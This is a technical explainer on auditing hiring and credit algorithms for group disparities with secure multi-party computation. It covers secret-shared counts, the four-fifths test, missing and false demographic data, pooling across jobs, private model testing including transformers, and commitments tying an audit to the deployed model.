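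Weighting detects only differences between people with different names or addresses. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows that weighting understates the disparity whenever one group does worse than the other within every combination of name and address. In its test on North Carolina's voter file, which records race, the true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the standard weighting estimate was 24.1.

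The correction raised the estimate to 48.5 points. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. That is plausible for party registration, but it fails if an employer or its software discriminates by name, and a hiring audit should be able to detect that kind of discrimination.

Errors can also exaggerate a disparity. BISG often labels members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white, so the people it labels as Black are poorer than Black people in general and may fare worse with lenders. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reviews mortgage studies, some of which found that proxies overestimate disparities and others that they underestimate them. *STRATA* reports that proxy errors biased the measured approval gap in small-business lending by up to 43%. An auditor with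 no true data on race cannot easily tell the direction of the error.

An employer that has people's names and addresses can estimate their race and ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), without MPC or anyone's cooperation. But BISG doesn't cover other protected attributes, and it can miss the disparity that an audit is meant to detect.

### When people decline to answer

Voluntary answers avoid these errors, but some people refuse to give them. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if refusal is unrelated to anything relevant, and missing at random if refusal depends only on facts the auditor has for everyone, such as education or the hiring decision. They are missing not at random if refusal still depends on the unknown attribute after the auditor accounts for those facts.

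In the running example, the measured impact ratio depends on who refuses:

| Who refuses | Selected in group A, among those who answer | Selected in group B, among those who answer | Measured impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| 40% of group B, whatever their result | 50 of 100 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| 60% of rejected applicants in both groups | 50 of 70 | 35 of 61 | 0.80 |
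| 30 rejected applicants from group B | 50 of 100 | 35 of 70 | 1.00 |

When 40% of group B refuse to answer regardless of their hiring result, the data are missing not at random. This distorts the apparent make-up of the applicant pool, but the impact ratio is still correct. The ratio becomes misleading when refusal is related to the hiring result, even if rejected applicants in both groups refuse at the same rate. If 60% of them refuse, the software narrowly passes the four-fifths rule.

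Selective refusal can also create an apparent disparity. If an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from each group and 25 rejected applicants from group A refuse to answer, the measured selection rates are 0.67 for group A and 0.50 for group B. The ratio is 0.75, so a system that treated the groups equally fails the test.

An auditor can use reweighting to correct for data that are missing at random. In the 60% case, the employer knows that it rejected 115 people, and 46 of them answered. Counting each of the 46 as 2.5 people restores the true rates of 0.50 and 0.35. The parties can do this inside the protocol without revealing who answered.

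Reweighting fails when only the 30 rejected applicants from group B refuse to answer. The auditor sees that 85 of 115 rejected applicants answered and gives each of those 85 the same extra weight. Both groups' selection rates fall to 0.425, so the ratio stays at 1.00. The auditor could instead predict the missing attributes from other data, but that brings back estimation errors.

The most cautious correction is to report a range. Group B's selection rate is 0.70 times group A's if all 30 refusals came from group B, and 1.30 times group A's if they all came from group A. With 15% of applicants refusing, there could therefore be a serious disparity in either direction, so the range, though accurate, is of little use to a regulator.

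A high response rate matters more than any of these corrections. A survey by He and colleagues asked 833 job seekers which audit designs they would accept, but how a hiring result affects willingness to answer remains an open question. This is a problem for a design that asks for the attribute after people know their result.

### False answers and false lists

The computing parties can reject invalid answers without reading them. If an applicant's device splits the number 30 instead of 1, that person will count as 30 members of group B. To prevent this, the parties can compute x² − x from their shares of the answer x and reveal the result. Modulo 101, the result is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and nonzero otherwise, so it doesn't reveal which of the two valid answers the applicant gave.

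This check cannot catch someone who ticks the wrong box. If a random 10% of each group did so, the measured rates would be 0.485 and 0.365, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.75. False answers mix the groups, much like the estimation errors that Xin and colleagues analyse. Signed identity documents or a register could confirm age or sex, though demanding proof may put off honest applicants. Ethnicity is harder to verify because it often depends on how people describe themselves.

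The employer has more to gain from cheating. It could invent nine successful applicants from group B and fill in the third party's form for them, which would raise that group's rate to 44 out of 109 and the impact ratio to 0.81. Detecting the fraud would require an outside check, such as comparing the supposed hires with payroll records.

A dishonest employer could use a register to learn people's race. It could attach the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to its applicants instead of 1s and 0s. A sum of 5 would show that the first and third applicants belong to the group and the others do not. A minimum group size would not prevent this. Google's *Private Join and Compute* does not check whether inputs are genuine, according to its instructions, which suggest code audits as a safeguard. An agency that offered such a service would need to inspect the employer's software or require a cryptographic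 proof that every value is 0 or 1.

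## Computing group disparities from recorded decisions

The simplest audit covers decisions that the deployer has already made and logged. Nobody has to run the model, and the only secret is which group each person belongs to. Let zᵢ be 1 if applicant i belongs to group B and 0 if the applicant belongs to group A. Let yᵢ be 1 if the employer selected the applicant and 0 if it did not. The audit needs two totals:

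- People in group B: Σ zᵢ
- Selections from group B: Σ yᵢzᵢ

The employer knows how many people applied and how many it selected, so subtracting the other group's totals gives the figures for group A. But if some applicants refuse to state their group, subtraction counts them all in group A, so the parties need shares of a second indicator for that group.

### An audit of eight applicants

Suppose eight people apply, the employer selects five, and all eight state their group. The employer and an independent third party hold additive shares of each answer, modulo 101.

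| Applicant | Selected (y) | In group B (z, secret) | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 58 | 43 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 88 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 33 | 69 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 76 | 25 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 95 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 88 | 14 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 45 | 56 |

To find the size of group B, each party adds up all its shares. To count the group's selections, each party adds up only its shares for applicants 1, 3, 4, 7 and 8.

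| | Employer's total | Third party's total | Combined, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8 | 97 | 4 |
| Selected applicants | 12 | 91 | 2 |

Group B has four members, and the employer selected two of them. Group A therefore has 8 − 4 = 4 members, of whom the employer selected 5 − 2 = 3. The selection rate is 0.75 for group A and 0.50 for group B, so the impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

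Because both parties know the decisions, each can compute its totals alone. They communicate only to combine these totals, so the number of values they exchange does not depend on the number of applicants.

If only the employer knows the decisions, the third party cannot tell which shares to add, so the parties need a secure multiplication for each applicant. They could use a Beaver triple, but oblivious transfer also works because yᵢ is only 0 or 1. For applicant 4, the third party draws a random mask, say 20, and offers two messages, 20 if the employer rejected the applicant and 20 + 69 = 89 if it selected them. The employer selected this applicant, so it takes 89 and adds its own share of 33, which gives 122, or 21 modulo 101. The third party keeps −20, or 81. These are shares of 1, the correct product, and the third party doesn't know which message the employer took.

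*Co-designing for Compliance* describes the decisions as known to the deployer and the operation as multiplication by a public number. Multiplying by a public number takes little computation, but here it requires letting the third party see the decisions too. An employer might reasonably object to giving another organisation a list of everyone it rejected, even under pseudonyms.

### The four-fifths test without division

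Division is slow inside a protocol, but the four-fifths test doesn't need it. Let s stand for selections and n for people, and let group 0 be the group with the higher selection rate. Group 1 passes if

s₁/n₁ ≥ (4/5) × s₀/n₀

Multiplying both sides by 5n₀n₁, which is positive, gives

5 × s₁ × n₀ ≥ 4 × s₀ × n₁

For the eight applicants, the left side is 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 and the right side is 4 × 3 × 4 = 48, so the employer fails. In the running example of 200 applicants, the left side is 17,500 and the right side is 20,000, so the employer fails again. If it had selected 40 applicants from group B instead of 35, both sides would be 20,000 and it would just pass.

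The test is cheaper still if both parties know the total number of applicants, N, and the total number of selections, S. Substituting N − n₁ for n₀ and S − s₁ for s₀ turns the difference between the two sides into

5Ns₁ − 4Sn₁ − s₁n₁

Only the last term multiplies two secrets, so the test takes one secure multiplication and one check of whether the result is negative. For the eight applicants, the result is 80 − 80 − 8 = −8.

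Modulo 101, −8 appears as 93. The parties treat numbers in the upper half of the range as negative, so a real audit needs a modulus large enough that positive results stay in the lower half and negative results in the upper half.

An empty group passes automatically because both sides of the comparison are then 0, so the protocol should check group sizes separately. If nobody knows in advance which group has the higher rate, the parties run the test in both directions and require a pass in each. With eight ethnic categories, they would run it for all 56 ordered pairs.

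Any other threshold works the same way. For nine-tenths, 10 and 9 replace 5 and 4. This flexibility may be useful because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is close to withdrawing its hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Releasing a verdict or the rates

The parties can choose to reveal only whether the employer passed. This keeps the group sizes and rates secret, which may make an employer more willing to take part. But a regulator deciding whether to investigate needs to know whether a failing impact ratio was 0.79 or 0.30, and whether a pass was based on eight applicants or eight thousand.

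Releasing the selection rates also lets the employer work out the size of each group, unless the rates are equal. In the running example, the employer knows that 200 people applied and that it selected 85. If it learns that the rates were 0.50 and 0.35, it can work out that each group had 100 members, because no other split produces 85 selections.

Different recipients can receive different results. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which the computing parties send their shares of the result to the investigator, who alone combines them. A regulator could receive the counts in this way while the public learns only the verdict. The counts are the most useful output for a regulator because it can calculate all the other figures from them, but small counts can expose individuals unless the parties suppress them or add noise.

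### True-positive rates and the label problem

The true-positive rate requires one more fact about each applicant. Let qᵢ be 1 if applicant i was qualified and 0 otherwise. The rate for group B is

Σ yᵢqᵢzᵢ / Σ qᵢzᵢ

If both parties know y and q, each can again add up its own shares alone. Suppose applicants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 were qualified. The employer's shares for these five add up to 82 and the third party's to 22, which together make 3 modulo 101, so three of the five are from group B. Without applicant 2, whom the employer rejected, the totals are 68 and 35, which make 2 modulo 101. The employer therefore selected two of the three qualified applicants from group B and both of those from group A, giving true-positive rates of 0.67 for group B and 1.00 for group A.

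The difficulty is deciding who was qualified. If the employer relabels applicant 2 as unqualified, group B's rate becomes 2/2 and the gap disappears. An employer that defines "qualified" as having a high score from its own software could make both rates 1.00 however biased the software is, because it would have selected everyone it calls qualified. *Co-designing for Compliance* reports that labelling applicants by hand is not feasible on a large recruitment platform, so companies must approximate qualifications with algorithmic matching scores, which may be biased. MPC cannot correct bad labels, so an independent assessment of even a random sample of applicants would be better evidence than a score for everyone from the system under audit.

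Suppose the audit must keep secret whether each person is qualified (q), was accepted (y) and belongs to group B (z). For a yes-or-no decision, Pentyala and colleagues' method then needs four secure multiplications per person, to compute qy, qz, yz and qyz. The other counts can be found by subtraction. For example, the number of qualified people in group B whom the employer rejected is Σqz − Σqyz. Their software then divides inside the protocol to produce the rates. In a test on 56 images that a model had to sort into seven categories, this part of the audit took 229 seconds with two parties and malicious security. Applying the model inside the protocol took another 42,516 seconds, but an audit of recorded decisions doesn't need that step.

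### Intersecting groups

An employer can treat two groups equally on average and still disadvantage people who belong to a particular combination of groups. Suppose 50 men and 50 women from each group apply:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Group B | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

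The impact ratio is 1.00 both by group and by sex. But women in group A and men in group B have a selection rate of 0.40, compared with 0.60 for the others, a ratio of 0.67.

To count the women in group B, the parties multiply two indicators for each applicant and sum the products. If zᵢ is 1 for members of group B and wᵢ is 1 for women, then zᵢwᵢ is 1 only for women in group B. Both values are secret, so each applicant requires one secure multiplication. The parties can find the other three combinations by subtraction. For example, the number of men in group B is Σz − Σzw. Each further attribute adds another multiplication, unless the applicant's browser computes the combination before splitting it into shares.

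The amount of data needed is a more serious problem. Two sexes, eight ethnic categories and three age bands make 48 combinations, so 200 applicants would leave an average of about four people in each.

### Sampling error

The rates of 0.50 and 0.35 are exact as a record of what happened to these 200 people. An auditor usually also wants to know whether the software would treat similar applicants in the same way, and chance affects who happens to apply. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying gap:

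0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) = 0.15 ± 0.135

The interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.285, so the gap could be negligible or nearly twice as large as the one observed. The usual approximation gives a corresponding interval of about 0.50 to 0.97 for the impact ratio. The data therefore suggest a disparity but do not establish that the underlying ratio is below 0.80.

A significance test checks whether chance alone could easily produce the observed gap. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of hiring software, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) follow EEOC guidance and count a disparity as adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. They divide the gap by the random variation expected if both groups had the same underlying rate, and call the gap significant if the result, z, is at least 1.96. For the 200 applicants,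 z is 2.15, so the disparity meets both conditions for adverse impact. For the eight applicants, z is only 0.73, so the gap is not significant. Normal approximations are poor for so few people, but that conclusion is hardly in doubt, since one more selection from group B would have made the rates equal.

The parties can run this test without division or square roots too. Squaring and rearranging the formula gives the condition for significance:

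N × (s₀n₁ − s₁n₀)² ≥ 3.84 × n₀ × n₁ × S × (N − S)

A protocol could return one of three verdicts: pass, fail or too little data. Reporting a statistically insignificant disparity as a pass would reward employers for having few applicants. If the parties release the counts, anyone who receives them can calculate confidence intervals without further cryptography. If they release only the impact ratio, nobody outside the protocol can tell how reliable the ratio is.

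### Pooling jobs and employers

An auditor can get larger samples by combining several jobs, but the combined figures may conceal what happened in each. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers on the hiring study, illustrates this in Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

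| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Pooling two jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither, as combining the north and south of the city did in the opening example. This happens if one group applies mainly for the job with the lower selection rate.

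Bommasani and colleagues found the first problem in practice. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which is above four-fifths, and pymetrics's own researchers had earlier reported similar results from pooled data.

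Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group in each affected position, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. A summary published by Stanford HAI, a university institute, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants was 30.7%.

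The 10.6% figure is adjusted for the number of tests. An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It applies a stricter standard to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions at or below 5%. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. The uncorrected figure may still be useful to an agency choosing which employers to investigate.

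Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, since they could not test many positions or count every affected applicant. The effect on the measured ratios is harder to predict. The study also did not measure who was qualified or whether the games predict job performance, so it does not establish that any employer broke the law. But the disparities appeared even though pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model it builds, which is a good reason to audit real decisions as well as test models before use.

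*Co-designing for Compliance* recommends reporting two averages across jobs, one that gives large jobs more weight and one that treats all jobs equally. This helps when a large, neutral job hides disparities in several small ones, but not in the warehouse example, where the jobs are the same size and the opposite gaps cancel out in both averages. Bommasani and colleagues' average of the impact ratios at individual positions was 0.839 for Black applicants, which would also pass. An audit should therefore report how many positions fail and how many people applied to them.

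Testing positions separately adds little computation, because the parties only have to add up their shares job by job. They must agree to do this before the audit, since nobody can recover the results for each job from a combined total. Bommasani and colleagues say that New York City's guidance for its mandatory audits of hiring software appears to call for merging data across positions and even employers. An MPC audit that followed that guidance could miss the disparities Bommasani and colleagues found, even if it computed the combined ratio correctly.

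## Testing a confidential model on confidential data

Recorded decisions exist only once a system is in use, but a regulator may want to test hiring software before anyone applies through it, and a bank may want to test a credit model before buying it. Testing requires running the model on test data, which normally means that either the model's owner sees the data or the data's owner sees the model. If neither owner will disclose theirs, the computing parties can run the model inside the protocol, on secret shares of the model and the data.

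Hiding the test data also makes cheating harder, because a deployer that could read the test file might recognise it and approve more people from group B than it normally would.

Running a large model inside the secure computation can take billions of secure multiplications per applicant, while counting recorded decisions takes at most a few. If the deployer may see everything except the protected attributes, it can run the model itself and secret-share the decisions, so the secure computation only has to count them. The auditor then has to trust the decisions the deployer supplies, unless the deployer adds a zero-knowledge proof that they came from the right model.

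### Running a model on secret shares

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results. The applicant passes if the total is positive. Suppose a lender's model gives a weight of 2 to years in a job and 3 to years without a missed payment, then subtracts 20. Someone with four years in a job and five without a missed payment scores 8 + 15 − 20 = 3 and gets the loan.

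The protocol keeps both the weights and the applicants' facts secret, so multiplying a weight by a fact takes a secure multiplication, and finding the sign of the total takes a comparison. A model with 47 weights needs about 9,400 multiplications and 200 comparisons to assess 200 applicants. The parties keep the decisions as shares and count them by group without revealing any individual decision.

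A neural network computes many layers of such weighted sums. Between layers it applies a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero, which takes another comparison for each number. To evaluate a decision tree, the parties have to make every comparison in the tree, since they cannot branch on secret data.

### Certifying a model and challenging its decisions

The 2018 design by Kilbertus and colleagues splits each protected attribute between the deployer and the regulator. Pentyala and colleagues, writing four years later, knew of no other work that had used MPC to detect or reduce bias in models. The design has separate procedures for certifying a finished model, training a new one and challenging a decision. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, lists what each side contributes and learns:

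| | Certification | Training | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer enters | Model, shares of protected attributes | Other facts about each person, shares of protected attributes | Model |
| Regulator enters | Other facts about each person, shares of protected attributes | Shares of protected attributes | The person's facts and decision, hash of the certified model |
| Deployer learns | Nothing | The trained model | Nothing |
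| Regulator learns | Whether the model passed and, if so, its hash | Nothing | Whether the hash and the decision match |

In the 2018 version, the deployer also learns whether its model passed certification. Only the deployer and the regulator run the protocol. Making every applicant a computing party would remove the need for a regulator, but would take far more computation and require everyone to be online at the same time.

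The hash is a short fingerprint of the model's weights. Two different models will almost never have the same hash, and the regulator cannot work out the weights from it. The parties compute it inside the protocol, which keeps the weights secret and ensures that the hash comes from the model they have just tested. This adds a fraction of a second.

The regulator needs the hash because a deployer could have one model certified and then use another. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a mortgage. She sends the regulator the facts she gave the lender and the decision she received. The lender enters its model into the protocol, which computes the model's hash and compares it with the certified hash. The protocol then applies the model to her facts and checks whether the result is also a refusal. If the lender enters the certified model but used a harsher one for her application, the decisions will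 differ.

This procedure catches a swapped model only if someone whose decision changed challenges it. If the swap affects 15 people and each has a 2% chance of bringing a challenge, the chance of at least one challenge is about 26%. If it affects 1,500 people, a challenge is practically certain, so the procedure deters large deployers better than small ones. The two sides must also agree on the facts. If an applicant sends the regulator a different income from the one on her application, an honest lender could fail the check.

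A more serious weakness is that the security proof, which covers the training procedure, assumes both parties follow the protocol and don't collude, even though the challenge procedure exists because the deployer might cheat. A lender willing to swap its model might also tamper with its messages during a challenge, so this part of the design needs security against malicious parties.

### Training under a fairness constraint

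The training procedure lets a deployer build a model that meets the fairness condition without seeing anyone's protected attribute. The parties start with all the weights at zero and improve them in small steps, each using 64 records. Whenever the model violates the condition, they add a penalty that pushes the weights back toward meeting it, and the penalty grows while the violation lasts. Only the deployer receives the final weights. The regulator receives no hash from this procedure, so later challenges are possible only if the finished model is also certified.

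Kilbertus and colleagues adapted the arithmetic to MPC. They stored each number with 16 binary digits before the point and 16 after it, and replaced the S-shaped logistic curve with three straight lines. They also used batches and datasets whose sizes were powers of two, so that the parties could average by dropping digits instead of dividing. Across five real datasets and one artificial one, the resulting models' accuracy stayed within 4% of a conventional method's. The researchers measured accuracy with separate, unencrypted code that imitated the protocol's arithmetic.

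The method worked least well on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. The model had to satisfy the condition for seven protected attributes at once, one of which applied to only 10 people in the training data. As the condition tightened, the model tended to give everyone a negative prediction, which made the groups' rates equal but the model useless.

### Why the constraint is not the four-fifths rule

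Kilbertus and colleagues wanted to limit the ratio between two groups' selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does. But a selection rate changes only when someone crosses the threshold, so it gives a training procedure little guidance about which way to adjust the weights. They used a linear approximation instead, which Zafar and colleagues had published in 2017:

|Aθ| − c ≤ 0, where A = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)xᵢ

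Here θ is the list of weights and c is a tolerance chosen in advance. For each of the n people, xᵢ is the list of facts about them and zᵢ is 1 if they belong to group B and 0 otherwise. The average of the zᵢ, z̄, is group B's share of the people. A doesn't depend on the model, so the parties can compute it once and then check any set of weights with a few multiplications.

Multiplying A by θ gives the covariance between group membership and score, which simplifies to

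Aθ = z̄(1 − z̄) × (average score in group B − average score in group A)

The constraint therefore limits the gap between average scores, whereas the four-fifths rule depends on how many people score above zero. These can differ widely:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 people, each scoring 1 | 35 people, each scoring 1.3 |
| Rejected | 50 people, each scoring −1 | 65 people, each scoring −0.7 |
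| Average score | 0 | 0 |

Aθ is 0, so this model satisfies the constraint however small the tolerance, but its impact ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Conversely, if the model selected 50 people from each group but gave those from group A much higher scores, the impact ratio would be 1.00 and the model could still violate the constraint. Kilbertus argues that equal selection rates bring the covariance close to zero in large samples. That is true if the two groups' scores have the same distribution apart from a shift, but not in general.

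The constraint also depends on the scale of the weights, which doesn't affect who is selected. Suppose everyone selected scores 1 and everyone rejected scores −1, again with 50 people selected from group A and 35 from group B. The averages are 0 and −0.3, so |Aθ| is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model fails. If the deployer divides every weight by 10, |Aθ| falls to 0.0075 and the model passes, although it selects the same people.

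Kilbertus and colleagues saw this happen with one of the training methods they rejected, which satisfied the constraint by shrinking the weights and left the selection rates unequal. The method they chose is less prone to this because ordinary training rewards confident predictions, which require large weights. Certification provides no such incentive to keep the weights large. A deployer could shrink its weights before submitting the model, and a later challenge would not reveal the problem because the shrunken model makes the same decisions. To apply the four-fifths rule itself, the parties have to score every applicant and count how many pass.

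### What the 2018 system cost

The table gives Kilbertus and colleagues' timings for logistic regression on a laptop.

| Dataset | Records | Facts per person | Certification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 512 | 24 | 250 ms | 1 minute |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 7 | 288 ms | 7 minutes |
| Adult (incomes) | 16,384 | 51 | 802 ms | 43 minutes |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 62 | 827 ms | 51 minutes |
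| Police stops | 65,536 | 23 | 765 ms | 111 minutes |

Training consisted of ten passes through the data. The timings assume semi-honest parties and exclude generating Beaver triples, which the parties could do overnight. Certification is fast partly because it checks the linear constraint instead of comparing every applicant's score with a threshold.

### Hiding the test data as well

PrivFair, a software library that Pentyala and colleagues released in 2022, also hides the facts that the regulator can read in the 2018 design. The model's owner secret-shares the weights, and an investigator secret-shares the test data, including the correct outcomes and each person's group. The two can run the protocol themselves or send the shares to three servers, at most one of which may be corrupt. In this design the investigator has to know everyone's group, though the protocol would let people send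 their own shares directly to the servers.

PrivFair can measure several kinds of disparity, including differences in selection rates and violations of equalized odds. Equalized odds requires two groups to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people the system approves. The earlier lender with equal selection rates had true-positive rates of 0.90 for group A and 0.60 for group B. It also approved 5 of the 50 applicants in group A who would default and 20 of the 50 in group B, which gave false-positive rates of 0.10 and 0.40. The lender therefore failed both requirements of equalized odds.

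To measure equalized odds, the servers run the model on each record and keep the predictions as shares. They use equality tests to turn each prediction and each correct outcome into a 0 or 1, then count and divide as they would for recorded decisions. If the model sorts people or images into more than two categories, the servers still run it only once on each record, but repeat the other steps for each category.

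Pentyala and colleagues designed the library for logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests and convolutional neural networks, which process images. They timed two models on cloud computers with a fast connection: a logistic regression model with 47 weights that rated 200 loan applicants, and the convolutional emotion-recognition network from the 56-image test mentioned earlier, which has 1.48 million weights.

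| | Parties | Semi-honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, 200 loan applicants | 2 | 3.3 seconds | 239 seconds |
| | 3 | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Equalized odds, 56 images | 2 | 98 minutes | 11.9 hours |
| | 3 | 30 seconds | 199 seconds |

These times include precomputation. Malicious security made the audit 5 to 72 times slower. For the images, the number of parties mattered much more, since two parties took about 200 times as long as three.

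For simple models, the results remove the main reason to settle for the linear constraint, because three servers running a protocol with malicious security can count the actual selections among 200 loan applicants in less than seven seconds.

Pentyala and colleagues argue that auditors should choose the strictest security because, unlike ordinary users of a model, they can wait for an answer. Whether this is practical depends on the number of parties. If running time grows in proportion to the amount of data, as the researchers expect, testing the network on 10,000 images with malicious security would take about 10 hours with three parties and 88 days with two.

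### Transformers

Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, are much larger. An ordinary computer running a transformer spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, but in MPC most of the time goes to nonlinear steps such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions using exponentials and division. According to *SecureRouter* (2026), BERT-base, a small transformer that can classify text, normally runs in under a second but can take more than a minute under MPC.

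Graphics processors and a trusted dealer make this much faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a system based on function secret sharing. The dealer splits a function, such as a test of whether a number is below a threshold, into two keys. Each server applies its key to a masked number and obtains a share of the answer without contacting the other server. The keys work only once, so every run of the model needs new keys.

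| Model | Tokens of input | Time per run | Keys per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 128 | 1.1 seconds | 14 GB |
| BERT-large | 128 | 3.0 seconds | 37 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 5.1 seconds | 66 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 8.9 seconds | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 10.6 seconds | 160 GB |

The times exclude generating and delivering the keys, and they apply to two semi-honest servers. Ma and colleagues also treat the model's weights as public unless they state otherwise, so auditing a confidential model could take longer. In their tests, BumbleBee, a two-party system running on ordinary processors, took 290 seconds to run BERT on 128 tokens. They caution that the hardware and protocols differ too much for a direct comparison.

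Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, review 62 systems. The largest model that any of them had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024, apart from one that uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. Public models have passed a trillion. The review projects how long three of the systems would take to produce one token with larger models:

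| | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer, keys excluded | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: two parties | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

SIGMA's figures look best partly because they omit the keys. For a model with 70 billion weights, the keys for one token would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and sending them over a fast local network would take 20 minutes.

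Of the 62 systems in the review, 55 assume semi-honest parties, meaning parties that follow the protocol, and only four, including Mosformer and SMASH, have malicious security. This matters more in an audit than in ordinary private use because a deployer under investigation has an obvious motive to cheat, and most of these systems don't protect against that.

Only seven of the systems run the original model exactly. The rest approximate or modify it to avoid slow steps, so an auditor who uses them tests a slightly different model from the one that makes the decisions. The difference may be small. Ma and colleagues' versions of BERT scored within 0.6 percentage points of the originals on standard language tasks. But overall accuracy can stay the same while individual decisions change, and those changes could fall mainly on one group. An auditor could check for this by running both versions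 on public data, or the deployer could use the approximate version for its real decisions.

### Which systems an auditor could test today

Secure multi-party computation is fast enough to test logistic regression models, even with malicious security. Many lenders could therefore have a credit model tested this way in minutes, if someone has suitable test data.

It is feasible to test a CV-sorting model the size of BERT, provided the parties trust each other to follow the protocol and trust the dealer not to collude with either of them. Ma and colleagues' system takes 5.3 seconds to run BERT-base on 512 tokens, so 1,000 short CVs would take about an hour and a half. A slower connection between the parties would make this longer. For 128 tokens, they project 9.9 seconds over a long-distance link, compared with the 1.1 seconds they measured.

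For language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the time a test takes depends on how the deployer uses them. A model that reads a short text and replies "yes" or "no" produces only one token. At 10.6 seconds each, 1,000 such decisions would take about three hours, plus the time to make and move 160 terabytes of keys. A model that writes out its reasoning first has to produce all of those tokens inside the protocol. At SIGMA's projected speed for 70 billion weights, 500 tokens of reasoning would take 16 hours for a single applicant.

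The protocol is still too slow to test the largest commercial models. The provider also has to run it, as *From Models to Services* (2026) points out. An employer that screens applicants with a rented language model therefore cannot arrange such a test without the provider's help, but it can still have its recorded decisions audited.

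## Tying the audit to the model in use

An impact ratio describes one model's decisions about one set of people. Even if the ratio is computed correctly, a lender could pass an audit and then switch to a harsher model, or pass because it knew the test cases in advance. The hash check in Kilbertus and colleagues' design can expose a swapped model, but only after someone challenges a decision.

### Commitments and proofs of inference

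A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden object, such as a model. To make one, a lender can join its model's weights to a long random number and publish the hash of the result. The hash identifies the weights without revealing them. The random number matters most for simple models. Without it, a competitor could discover a model's three small whole-number weights by hashing every possible combination and looking for a match.

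A commitment doesn't show which model made a particular decision. For that the lender needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In a proof of inference, the statement is that the committed model gives this decision for this applicant. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe how a customer would use one:

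1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model. The auditor tests the committed model and, if it passes, can sign the commitment.
2. An applicant sends the lender the facts for a loan application.
3. The lender returns its decision with a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

If a different model produced the decision, the check will almost certainly fail.

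One way to build such proofs uses authentication tags, like those that stop cheating in MPC. Take the earlier lender, whose model multiplies years in a job by 2 and years without a missed payment by 3, then subtracts 20. A checker holds a secret key, here 7, and a random mask for each weight. The lender holds the weights and their tags, each of which is the key times the weight plus the mask. A preparatory protocol gives both sides these numbers without showing the checker the weights or the lender the key. Modulo 101:

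| | Lender's weight | Checker's mask | Lender's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in a job | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| Years without a missed payment | 3 | 20 | 41 |
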